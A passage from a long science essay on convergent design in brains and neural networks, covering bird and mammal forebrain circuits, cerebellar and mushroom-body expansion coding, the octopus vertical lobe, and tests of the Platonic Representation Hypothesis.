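Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest why evolution would produce layers twice. The image from the eye is a two-dimensional map, and the simplest way to preserve a map is to project it onto a sheet. Each point then needs several kinds of analysis, for edges, brightness and color, so the sheets stack up into layers. This explanation is plausible, but it applies only to information that arrives as a map.

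Birds do much of their planning and decision-making with the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which lacks the layers found in its mammalian counterpart, the prefrontal cortex. Andreas Nieder and colleagues recorded from the NCL while crows reported whether they had seen a faint signal. When the signal was so faint that the crows noticed it only about half the time, the activity of NCL neurons matched the birds' answers rather than whether the signal had appeared. These recordings are hard to reconcile with the idea that only layered tissue can support this kind of processing, though they don't prove that the NCL makes the decision.

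The two brains are also alike on a larger scale. A map of the connections in the pigeon forebrain has a few densely connected hubs, including the NCL, just as the prefrontal cortex is a hub in mammals. Their detailed wiring differs more. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, integrator neurons send more signals back to the other two stations in birds than in mammals. Input neurons in the DVR also connect directly to the striatum, which helps select movements, while mammals make less use of this direct route.

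### Three studies of cell types

Karten concluded that birds and mammals inherited their circuit from a common ancestor. The anatomist Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium, so he concluded that they evolved separately. Their dispute is an example of the general problem of telling convergence from homology. Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 added new evidence.

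*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues) compared how the circuit develops in chicks, mice and geckos. The researchers injected embryos with a chemical that cells take into their DNA before dividing. Mature neurons don't divide, so a labeled neuron must have formed soon after the injection.

In the chick's DVR, the first neurons to form became input neurons. In the mouse, other kinds formed before the input neurons, and the last to form became integrators. In the chick's hyperpallium, neurons formed at the same stage ended up in all three stations. Geckos followed the chick's order in the DVR and an order similar to the mouse's in the cortex above it, but the gecko finding comes from only eight embryos.

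The same team then examined which genes were active in early-forming neurons from chicks and mice, using 3,123 cells from each. A computer grouped the cells by similarity. Every group of inhibitory neurons, which quiet the cells they signal to, was a mixture of both species. But four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which activate other cells, came almost entirely from one species. The team concluded that birds and mammals inherited their inhibitory neurons and evolved the rest of the circuit separately.

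In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) surveyed the whole chicken pallium from embryo to adult, including about 92,000 adult cells, and compared it with those of mice and reptiles. Inhibitory neurons were again mostly shared, as were the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Elsewhere the excitatory types had diverged. Bastienne Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types."

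*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck et al., 2025) compares brain cells by their enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when genes switch on. The researchers trained separate neural networks for humans, mice and chickens to recognize a cell's type from its active enhancers, then gave the human and mouse networks chicken DNA. The networks matched supporting cells almost one to one, and inhibitory neurons were also very similar across species. Excitatory neurons had diverged more. Those in the deep layers of the neocortex most closely matched neurons in the mesopallium, a part of the bird's DVR, while those in the upper layers most closely matched neurons in the hyperpallium and nidopallium.

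All three papers found a similarity between the mesopallium and deep cortical neurons, but they don't establish whether it is homologous or convergent. Zaremba and colleagues called it a homology in a 2024 draft, but their published abstract describes only similar gene activity. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues consider cells with similar gene activity convergent if they come from different parts of the embryo, whereas other researchers would call the same cells homologous.

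The case for convergence therefore depends on the assumption that an inherited circuit would still form in the same place and order. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues support this assumption by pointing to the cerebellum, whose circuit forms in a tightly conserved order across these animals. However, evolution can change how an embryo builds a structure without changing the structure itself, and they acknowledge that their methods can't rule this out. They favor convergence partly because nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians, which would probably have it if it were much older than birds and mammals.

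They also speculate that both lineages reached the same circuit because it is efficient. They support this with a simulation that connected thousands of model neurons at random, adding them on either the chick's or the mouse's schedule. Both schedules led to similar activity in this simple network, but the network had no task to perform and no energy budget, so the simulation can't show that the circuit is efficient.

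In birds, Zaremba and colleagues found that neurons in the hyperpallium and the nidopallium start in different parts of the embryo but come to use many of the same genes late in development. This suggests that one cell type can develop by different routes within the same animal. It doesn't show that the cell type evolved twice independently, because both regions share one genome and may switch on the same genetic program.

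Experts interviewed by Quanta Magazine disagreed about whose ideas the results supported. Maria Tosches, who studies vertebrate brain development, thought they favored Puelles, while Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought they better reflected Karten's ideas. The three papers are also not fully independent, since Fernando García-Moreno helped lead two of them. All three studied chickens, which nobody has found to be comparable to apes in intelligence.

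Later work has begun to fill that gap. *Structural innovations and neurogenic continuity define avian brain development and evolution* maps the brain of the budgerigar, a small parrot, and reports that the excitatory neurons above and below a boundary in the mesopallium nearly mirror each other. This fits the late resemblance that Zaremba and colleagues found in chickens. In *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used viruses to trace connections between two visual areas in pigeons. Signals run both ways, but mostly forward from the input area, as in mammalian vision.

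The dispute over ancestry continues. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) emphasizes that many cell types have survived across vertebrates even where the surrounding tissue looks completely different. Puelles's argument depends on the basic divisions of the embryonic pallium, and *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how many there are.

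How alike the two brains look depends on the level of description:

| Level of description | Birds and mammals | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Physical medium | Both use neurons with similar inhibitory types; many excitatory types differ | Inherited, then partly diverged |
| Hardware organization | Layers in the sensory areas of both; clusters elsewhere in birds | Probably convergent in sensory areas |
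| Network structure | Three-station circuits and a few central hubs in both; feedback differs | Circuits probably convergent; hubs unsettled |
| Learned representations | Neurons that track what the animal reports seeing in both | Unknown |

### More neurons per gram

For *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz, Pavel Němec and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species. They turned brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counted the neurons in a small sample and multiplied to estimate the total. Songbird and parrot brains had on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) reports four times as many as in rodent brains of the same mass. The counts reached 2.17 billion in songbirds and 3.14 billion in parrots. Crows and parrots also have an unusually large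 share of their neurons in the pallium, so the largest-brained species have as many there as some primates with much bigger brains.

In the University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* (2016), Tecumseh Fitch, a member of the team, attributes the difference to layout. The neocortex stays at six layers, so it can add neurons only by spreading sideways. This puts neurons farther apart, so they need longer, thicker connections, which take up almost half of the human cortex. Birds can put clusters of neurons wherever they need them and keep the connections short. Ströckens and colleagues (2022) add that the mass of the pallium in songbirds and parrots grows in proportion to its number of neurons, which implies that the average cell doesn't get bigger as the brain does.

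Both layouts are responses to the need to limit wiring, which Cannell and the designers of AI chips also emphasize. Flight made extra weight a greater disadvantage for birds, and *Bird brains*, a commentary on the neuron counts, attributes their light, dense brains to that pressure. Flight can't be the whole explanation, because bats also fly but have a layered neocortex, and pigeons have fewer neurons than parrots.

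Bird neurons also seem to use less energy than mammalian ones. According to Scientific American, Kaya von Eugen and colleagues measured how much glucose pigeon brains used per gram, then divided that by the number of neurons per gram from the 2016 study. A pigeon neuron used about a third as much energy as the average mammalian neuron. This doesn't show that bird brains are three times as efficient, because a smaller neuron may do less computation. Cannell's estimate for the human brain, for instance, depends on synapses rather than neurons.

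Even so, these results are evidence that the mammalian layout is not the only efficient one. The ratio of neurons in the pallium to neurons in the cerebellum also differs between birds and mammals. It is about 0.26 across mammalian groups, but *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports 0.98 in songbirds and 1.6 in parrots. A researcher who had studied only mammals could easily have mistaken their fixed ratio for a constraint on all brains.

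No bird has a brain close to the size of a human's, so nobody knows whether clusters would keep their advantage at that scale. A designer free of evolutionary history could test this. They could also mix the two layouts more than birds do, using sheets for maps and clusters for everything else.

*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that birds and mammals share and that may be hard to replace in complex thought: many neurons in the areas that combine information, a region like the prefrontal cortex, a rich supply of the chemical dopamine to those areas, and similar activity during working memory. The evidence for convergence is strongest for neuron numbers. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* compares 251 species and finds that birds and mammals separately increased both brain size and neuron numbers. The evidence is weaker for dopamine, because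 both lineages inherited it and only its heavy use in these areas could have evolved separately. Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to build an intelligent brain "at least within vertebrates", but she called the possibilities outside vertebrates "a wild west".

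## Learning circuits in insects, octopuses and the cerebellum

Insects and octopuses are a harder test of convergence than birds and mammals, which both inherited the basic plan of a vertebrate brain. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. Yet much the same layout appears in the fly's center for learning about smells, the octopus's center for visual learning, and the cerebellum, which vertebrates use to learn skilled movements.

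### The shared circuit

The fly's center is called the mushroom body. A fly learns to avoid a smell roughly as follows:

1. About 130 neurons bring in signals about smells.
2. These fan out to about 2,000 small neurons called Kenyon cells. Each takes input from only about six kinds of smell signal and fires only when several of its inputs are active together.
3. A single large inhibitory neuron keeps most Kenyon cells silent, so any one smell activates only a small share of them.
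4. The Kenyon cells fan in to a few dozen output neurons, which steer the fly toward the smell or away from it.
5. If an electric shock accompanies the smell, other neurons release dopamine. This weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to the output neurons that favor approach.

In the cerebellum, the input lines are mossy fibers, the small cells are granule cells and the output cells are Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell also receives one climbing fiber, which signals errors.

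### How expansion separates patterns

In *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex* (1969), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that the small cells, called granule cells, each detect one small group of active fibers. Suppose two situations each activate 10 fibers and share 8 of them. An output cell connected directly to the fibers would have difficulty distinguishing the situations, because 80% of the active inputs are the same.

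An added layer could have one small cell for every possible group of four fibers, with each cell firing only if all four of its fibers are active. Ten fibers contain 210 groups of four, so each situation would activate 210 small cells. The 8 shared fibers contain only 70 such groups, so the overlap would fall from 80% to 33%. If the situations shared 5 fibers, it would fall from 50% to about 2%.

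For large patterns, the overlap is about (W/L)^R, where L is the number of active fibers, W the number shared and R the number of fibers a small cell needs. A real cerebellum has only a sample of the possible groups. Marr estimated that about 7,000 mossy fibers reach a cat's Purkinje cell through 200,000 granule cells, whereas 7,000 fibers can form about 100 trillion groups of four. The method still works because a random sample has about the same percentage overlap as the full set.

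James Albus, an engineer at NASA, independently developed a similar theory. *A Theory of Cerebellar Function* (Albus, 1971) compared the cerebellum to the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The Perceptron's output cell multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Such a cell can't learn to fire only when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is active. To fire for A alone and for B alone, it needs both weights to exceed θ, and to stay silent with no input, it needs θ to be at least zero. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds θ, so the cell fires when both inputs are active. An extra layer that gives each of the four input combinations its own small cells makes the problem trivial, because the output cell can learn each combination separately.

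N fibers that are each on or off can form 2^N patterns, so a separate cell for every pattern would require far too many cells. Albus proposed a compromise, with 100 small cells for each input fiber and only 1% of them active at a time. This allows more than 100^N combinations, far more than the circuit needs. It also speeds up learning, because each small cell takes part in only about 1% of patterns, so learning one pattern barely disturbs the others.

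Marr expected learning to strengthen the connections from granule cells to Purkinje cells, while Albus argued that it must mostly weaken them. The standard view today is closer to Albus's. Direct tests of the coding idea took much longer, because granule cells are tiny and tightly packed. According to the review *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (2026), one early test failed to support the idea, and recordings have only recently shown that granule cell activity is sparse and combines different inputs as the theory requires.

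### The best number of inputs

A small cell with too few inputs adds nothing new, and one with too many resembles its neighbors. A fly has about 50 kinds of smell signal. That allows only 50 different cells with one input each, and 1,225 with two, which is still fewer than the number of Kenyon cells. Three inputs allow 19,600 combinations. But if each cell sampled 25 of the 50 signals, any two cells would share half their inputs on average and would often fire together. Two cells with seven inputs each share only about one on average.

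Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues, in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity* (2017), made this trade-off precise by calculating the dimension of the small cells' activity:

dimension = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

Here the λ_i are the variances of the activity along its independent directions. If 2,000 cells vary independently by equal amounts, the dimension is 2,000, and if they all rise and fall together, it is 1. A higher dimension lets an output cell learn more distinctions. The calculated best number of inputs per cell was close to the measured number, which is about four for granule cells and six or seven for Kenyon cells.

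Later measurements and simulations mostly support small numbers of inputs per cell. Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, traced 53 granule cells in a mouse and found an average of 4.00 inputs each. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2024) reports that fly Kenyon cells that handle vision instead of smell take between one and seven inputs. In simulations for *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation in feedforward networks* (2017), a layer of granule cells with four inputs each sped up learning, but a layer with 16 inputs each could make learning slower than having no granule cell layer. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (2023) found that a small number of inputs worked well on every task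 tried, although the best share of active cells depended on the task.

Theory and anatomy agree impressively well, but individual flies differ more than a precise optimum would suggest. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024) compared two wiring maps and found about 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side of one fly's brain but only 1,917 on the mapped side of another's. In one class of Kenyon cell, the fly with fewer cells had nearly twice as many input contacts per cell, according to *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (2025). Either the best number of inputs per cell depends on how many cells there are, or the circuit works well over a wide range of input numbers. *Flexible neural connectivity under constraints on total connection strength* (2020) proposes a rival explanation for why cells have so few inputs.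 It suggests that a cell can support only a limited total connection strength, and that its number of inputs reflects how many ways it can divide up that total.

Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also found that dense wiring becomes better if errors can adjust the connections into the small cells as well as those out of them. Gradient descent adjusts both, so four inputs per cell may be close to ideal for a cerebellum but a poor choice for an artificial network, even one with the same overall layout.

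### Random wiring

To make the calculation possible, Marr assumed that mossy fibers connect to granule cells at random, though he suspected that this was false. Han and colleagues found that pairs of granule cells shared inputs less often than expected by chance, given how far their branches reach. Some cells also connected disproportionately to one chemical type of mossy fiber. An earlier wiring study found more sharing than expected by chance, and nobody has yet explained the difference. *Hybrid neural networks* describes one class of Kenyon cell in the fly that samples smell signals broadly and another that takes a biased selection.

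The next stage of the cerebellum looks more random. Each granule cell's axon passes many Purkinje cells, and Marr and Albus assumed that it connects to almost all of them. In *Random innervation of cerebellar Purkinje cells as a substrate for diverse representational learning*, Holtrup, Khajeh and Lee (2026) found that Purkinje cells in a mouse connect to only about half the axons they touch. The connections seemed to form by chance. When an axon touched the same Purkinje cell in two places, a connection at one did not make a connection at the other more likely.

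Their simulations suggest a use for the missing half. Purkinje cells work in groups, and if all the cells in a group received the same inputs, they would tend to make the same mistakes. Random differences in their inputs make the cells respond differently, so a majority vote can correct some errors. But this advantage depended on a learning rule, based on indirect evidence, in which more active cells change more. Nobody has shown that real Purkinje cells benefit in this way.

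### One input per cell in the octopus

The octopus's learning center, the vertical lobe, contains about 25 million cells, roughly half the cells in its central nervous system. To map the lobe's wiring, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues cut a small block of it from one octopus into 892 slices and traced the cells through them with an electron microscope (*Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, 2023). About 1.8 million fibers, carrying mainly visual information, fan out to some 22 million small cells, which converge on about 65,000 output cells.

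| Circuit | Input fibers | Small cells | Inputs per small cell | Output cells | Main site of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly mushroom body, one side | About 130 for smell | 1,900 to 2,600 | About 6 | A few dozen | Small cells to output cells |
| Cat cerebellum, around one Purkinje cell | About 7,000 | About 200,000 | 4 to 5 | 1 | Small cells to output cells |
| Octopus vertical lobe | 1.8 million | 22 million | 1 | 65,000 | Input fibers to small cells |

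The octopus circuit superficially resembles the other two, but each of its small cells takes input from just one fiber, so no cell can detect a combination of fibers. The layer copies each fiber's signal to about 12 small cells without separating similar patterns. In Marr's formula, R is 1, and two patterns that share 80% of their fibers still share 80% of their small cells.

The octopus also learns at a different point in the circuit. Repeated activity strengthens the connection from the input fiber to the small cell, a change that depends on nitric oxide. Bidel and colleagues propose that when an octopus learns to avoid a target, the small cells that represent the target's features respond more strongly and so drive the output cells harder, which suppresses the urge to attack. In 2011, Tal Shomrat and colleagues found that cuttlefish, which are related to octopuses and have a similar lobe,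 instead strengthen the connections from small cells to output cells. The layout evidently doesn't determine where learning happens.

The octopus has to combine its inputs, and Bidel and colleagues suggest that a bundle of several hundred small cells and a few larger ones does the job of a single Kenyon cell. The larger cells make up only 1.6% of the lobe, but each takes in dozens to hundreds of inputs. They probably inhibit the output cells in proportion to overall activity. In a follow-up, *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025) found several types of these larger cells. One type gets 79% of its input directly from the visual fibers, while another gets 63% from the small cells.

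The idea that a bundle acts as one unit is plausible, but it is inferred from the anatomy, not from recordings of a bundle's activity. There is stronger evidence that each small cell receives a single input. The researchers fully traced the connections of 28 small cells within the block, and a smaller sample from another part of the same lobe showed the same kinds of connection. If the finding holds across the lobe, the small cells in such a circuit don't have to combine inputs, although they do in flies and mammals.

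### Inherited or evolved separately

These circuits count as convergent only if the animals' common ancestor lacked them. Nicholas Strausfeld, who studies insect and crustacean brains, has long argued that mushroom bodies are older than most researchers thought. *Mushroom body evolution demonstrates homology and divergence across Pancrustacea* (Strausfeld, Wolff and Sayre, 2020) concludes that insects and crustaceans inherited them from a shared ancestor. But *An insect-like mushroom body in a crustacean brain* (2017) notes that several groups between insects and the crustaceans with the most insect-like mushroom bodies on the evolutionary tree have none. If the 2020 paper is right, those groups must have lost them.

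A bolder proposal extends this shared ancestry to vertebrates. It relies on deep homology, in which distantly related species build similar structures using genetic machinery inherited from a common ancestor. *Shore crabs reveal novel evolutionary attributes of the mushroom body* (2021) matches the mushroom body to the hippocampus because the two occupy corresponding positions near the front of the brain and share some genes and circuit features. Some marine worms also have mushroom bodies, and *Whole-body connectome of a segmented annelid larva* (2025) maps them in a three-day-old larva.

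The evidence against such an ancient origin comes mainly from animals that lack mushroom bodies. *Lophotrochozoan neuroanatomy* (2011) found no clear ones in a ribbon worm and notes that octopuses and their relatives have none either. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* (2022) does report molecular similarities between cells in the octopus's vertical lobe and Kenyon cells in flies, but these could come either from a common ancestor of the two circuits or from two new circuits that separately recruited the same old genes for learning.

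Even if the mushroom body and the hippocampus share an ancestor, the cerebellum doesn't share it. *Shore crabs* rejects the cerebellum as a match because it lies farther back in the brain. The similarity between the cerebellum's granule cells and the mushroom body's Kenyon cells therefore remains good evidence of convergence. Flies are also more closely related to octopuses than to vertebrates, yet they resemble vertebrates in the number of inputs per small cell. Common descent doesn't easily explain that pattern, which suggests that combining a few inputs per cell is efficient, though the octopus manages without it.

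### Did neurons evolve twice?

All three circuits are made of neurons, so their similarity can't show whether learning systems need neurons. The best natural test is the comb jelly, a transparent sea animal that has neurons and swims with rows of beating hairs. In 2023, Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared how genes are grouped on the chromosomes of different animals and concluded that comb jellies branched off before all other living animals. Sponges, which branched off later on this account, have no neurons, so either neurons evolved twice or sponges lost them.

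In most nervous systems, each neuron is a separate cell. Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems*, found that the neurons in the nerve net beneath a comb jelly's skin are fused and share one continuous membrane. This supports the idea that comb jelly nervous systems evolved separately but doesn't prove it, because a net inherited from an ancestor shared with other animals could have fused later.

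The result also came from small, newly hatched animals, and *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* (2023) raises the question of whether larger nervous systems and other species have the same arrangement. *Revisiting nerve nets* (2026) reports fused neurons in a second comb jelly net. It also describes a net in the freshwater animal *Hydra* in which 20 connected neurons had no synapses between them. Separate cells that signal through synapses are therefore not the only way to build a working nervous system. But comb jellies and *Hydra* behave far more simply than an octopus, so they don't show that a fused net could support advanced learning.

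### Replaying evolution

Biologists have argued about this kind of evidence for decades. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were rerun, small accidents would send it down a different path, probably one without anything like humans. Simon Conway Morris, whose work on 500-million-year-old fossils Gould had relied on, drew the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected hundreds of cases of convergence and argued that there are few good solutions, so evolution would find most of them again, including intelligence.

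Counting cases can't settle this, because they include different kinds of evidence. The philosopher Russell Powell separates repetition caused by constraints outside the organism, such as the laws of optics, from repetition caused by shared developmental machinery. When two related species evolve the same feature using genes and growth processes they both inherited, the reason may be that those processes could produce little else. Such cases are compatible with Gould's view, since a different early accident would have left animals with different machinery. In *Contingency and Convergence*, Powell (2020) partly defends Gould on these grounds, then argues that some features, including image-forming eyes and perhaps complex cognition, recur because of external constraints.

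By this standard, bird and mammal forebrains are relatively weak evidence, because both develop from the pallium of a vertebrate embryo. Granule cells and Kenyon cells are stronger evidence, since they develop in different regions of very different brains. The mathematics of overlapping patterns also offers an explanation for their similarity, and it would apply equally to silicon circuits. That mathematics favors a layer that separates patterns, but it doesn't require neurons, and Litwin-Kumar's exception shows that even the number of inputs depends on how the system learns.

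### Constraints that designers don't share

Some features that animal brains share may be ways around the limits of living cells. Albus noted that a granule cell excites every cell it signals to, whereas a weight in a Perceptron can be positive or negative. The cerebellum therefore needs additional inhibitory cells. Inhibitory cells also keep activity low in the fly's brain and probably in the octopus's. An artificial network can use negative weights instead, and a program can keep only the most active 1% of units by sorting them.

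Brains also rely on chemicals such as dopamine and nitric oxide to control learning. These spread through tissue and reach many connections at once, so they carry little information about how each one contributed to an error. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate correction for every weight. Since Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that guided learning favors dense wiring, this difference could change which design is best for the whole circuit.

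Random wiring may also have a biological explanation. Albus put the number of granule cells in a human brain at 30 billion, with at least 100 for every mossy fiber, which means up to 300 million fibers. Identifying one of 300 million fibers takes about 28 bits, so listing four inputs for every granule cell would take about 3.4 trillion bits. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, so it can encode a rule for growing connections but not an arbitrary list of them. Brains would therefore have a good deal of random wiring even if a carefully chosen pattern worked better, whereas the designer of an artificial network can store the list.

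Finally, evolution works by small changes, and the animal has to survive each one. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2020) describes a growth process that tolerates such changes. When experimenters changed the ratio of input neurons to Kenyon cells, each Kenyon cell still grew about the same number of input branches, and the input neurons adjusted to match. A mutation that adds Kenyon cells therefore doesn't ruin the circuit, but the same process makes it harder for evolution to reach a very different circuit. An octopus lineage could switch from one input per small cell to four only if every intermediate form learned well enough to live, whereas an engineer can build both versions from scratch and test them on the same task.

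## Features that separately trained networks share

Researchers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a neural network many times from different random starting weights, or train different networks on different data, and check whether the same features appear. This tests for convergence in learned representations, the patterns of activity that stand for what a system perceives.

### Edge detectors

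In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to a bar or edge at one place and one angle. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a short program could arrive at similar detectors from photographs alone. The program describes each small patch of a photograph as a sum of filters, which are little patterns of light and dark. It looks for the filters that make this cost as small as possible:

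cost = Σ_x [I(x) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x)]² + λ Σ_i |a_i|

Here I(x) is the brightness at point x, φ_i is a filter and a_i is the amount of that filter in the patch. The first term is the error in the description. The second is a penalty, with weight λ, on every filter the program uses. It favors a sparse code, in which most of the amounts are close to zero. One filter at strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while two filters at strength 0.7 have the same energy but a penalty of 1.4. The absolute value is one of several penalties that Olshausen and Field tried. The program finds the amounts that minimize the sum of the two terms for a patch, adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the remaining error, and moves on to other patches. Eventually most of its filters are short edges and bars at various angles.

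Edges suit a sparse code because most of a photographed scene is smooth surface, with sudden changes in brightness where one object ends and another begins. An edge filter therefore barely responds to most patches and responds strongly to a few. Olshausen and Field also ran the same program on artificial images. It learned single-pixel filters from images of scattered single pixels and grating filters from images of striped gratings, which shows that the images determined the features.

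Networks trained for a different objective also develop edge filters. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet in 2012 to name the objects in photographs. Its training did not penalize activity, yet its first layer learned filters for edges and patches of color from the photographs. A hardware limit sorted these filters into two groups. The network was too big for the memory of one graphics chip, so the team split it across two chips that exchanged little data. In every training run, the filters on one chip mostly ignored color, and those on the other mostly responded to it.

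Energy may explain why brains use sparse codes, because spikes use a lot of it. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) attribute the similarities between brains and artificial networks to a physical constraint, but they also give an alternative explanation, that both receive similar images, do similar tasks and have similar wiring. This alternative is enough to explain why both have edge detectors.

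Deeper layers of separately trained networks are less alike than early ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the front of one image network to the back of another through a small trained adapter. The combination worked even when one network had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places, but early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

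### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. They named the idea after Plato's ideal reality behind appearances. Their main test compares models that have seen only images with models that have read only text:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with its caption.
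2. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption.
3. For each picture, find the ten other pictures whose lists are most similar. For its caption, find the ten most similar captions.
4. Count how many of the ten pictures match the ten captions, divide by ten, and average over the whole set.

Two models with identical neighbors would score 1, and chance would give about 0.01. The score rose roughly linearly with the language model's skill at predicting text but reached only 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbors in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike than the weaker ones.

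"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) suggests three reasons why separately trained networks develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, and there are fewer of these than complex ones.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized world. Some training methods teach a network to judge whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. A perfect learner of this kind makes the similarity of a and b equal, up to a constant, to

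log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of the two occurring together. If dogs and leashes each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50, so the network represents them as similar. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The ratios are then the same in pictures as in words, and both learners arrive at the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't pair off like this. As Huh and colleagues concede, it is hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

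This convergence doesn't depend on heat or bandwidth. If anything, tight physical limits would work against it by keeping networks small, since small networks are expected to differ. Huh and colleagues add that a specialized system may do better with shortcuts that don't model reality, and that such shortcuts will become more attractive if energy and computing power run short.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

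Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons bigger models can look more alike without being so. Global measures, which compare the similarities among all the items at once, give a positive score even to unrelated networks, and the score grows with the number of values each network uses to represent an item. Studies also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match.

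To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, recalculated the score many times, and counted only the part of the original score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's skill and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard global measure of similarity, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbors. They concluded that models come to place the same items close together but not at the same distances, and called this the Aristotelian view, after Plato's student.

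The correction may go too far. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction changed a correlation in one family of language models from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from each model's features without comparing any two models, which suggests that the drop comes from correcting the highest score across many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction. Global convergence is therefore an open question.

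Shared neighbors can also mislead, because two models may agree only for lack of alternatives. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set to 15 million. The vision model could then find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

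Shi and colleagues point out that at least part of the fall comes from a stricter test, since the ten nearest items are closer together in a larger set. Koepke and colleagues largely agree, because the overlap held steady when they compared the nearest 1% of items instead. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 under the same strict test. Vision and language models evidently share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. The trend may also have ended, because newer language models that score higher on reasoning tests resemble vision models less than it predicted.

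Representations match much more closely when models are trained on the same kind of data. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed this for text. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, and two models' lists for the same passage usually have nothing visibly in common. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between two models without showing it any passage in both forms. It learned to produce lists that a second network couldn't distinguish from real ones, to recover the original list after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages. This was possible only if the two sets of lists had much the same geometry.

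When the models were built on different base networks, the translated list was closest to the correct one among about 8,000 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases. Accuracy was much lower on medical records, which were unlike the training text: 60% for one pair of models and 1% for another, compared with about 0.01% by chance. The method was also unstable, so the team had to run it several times and pick the best result.

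In the same experiment, the untranslated lists from three pairs of models were already enough to pick out the right passage essentially every time. All the models in those pairs were built on BERT, an earlier Google language model, so they very probably inherited a common set of coordinates from it. The pairs with different base networks are better evidence of convergence, but those models were also all transformers trained on human text with similar objectives.

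### Same outputs, different insides

Networks can do the same job with different representations. *Learning the identity* (2026) explains that if any reversible change is applied to the output of a network's first half and undone at the start of the second half, the whole network behaves exactly as before. Training determines which version appears. In the simple networks the paper studies, gradient descent favored the same kind of solution from many starting points. Some of the similarity among today's networks may therefore come from their shared training method, and a different learning rule could remove it.

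*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favorites from 15 at a time. A small network drew each picture by computing the color of each point from its position. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues replaced the first one's weights with random ones and used gradient descent to train it to draw the skull again. The two pictures looked identical.

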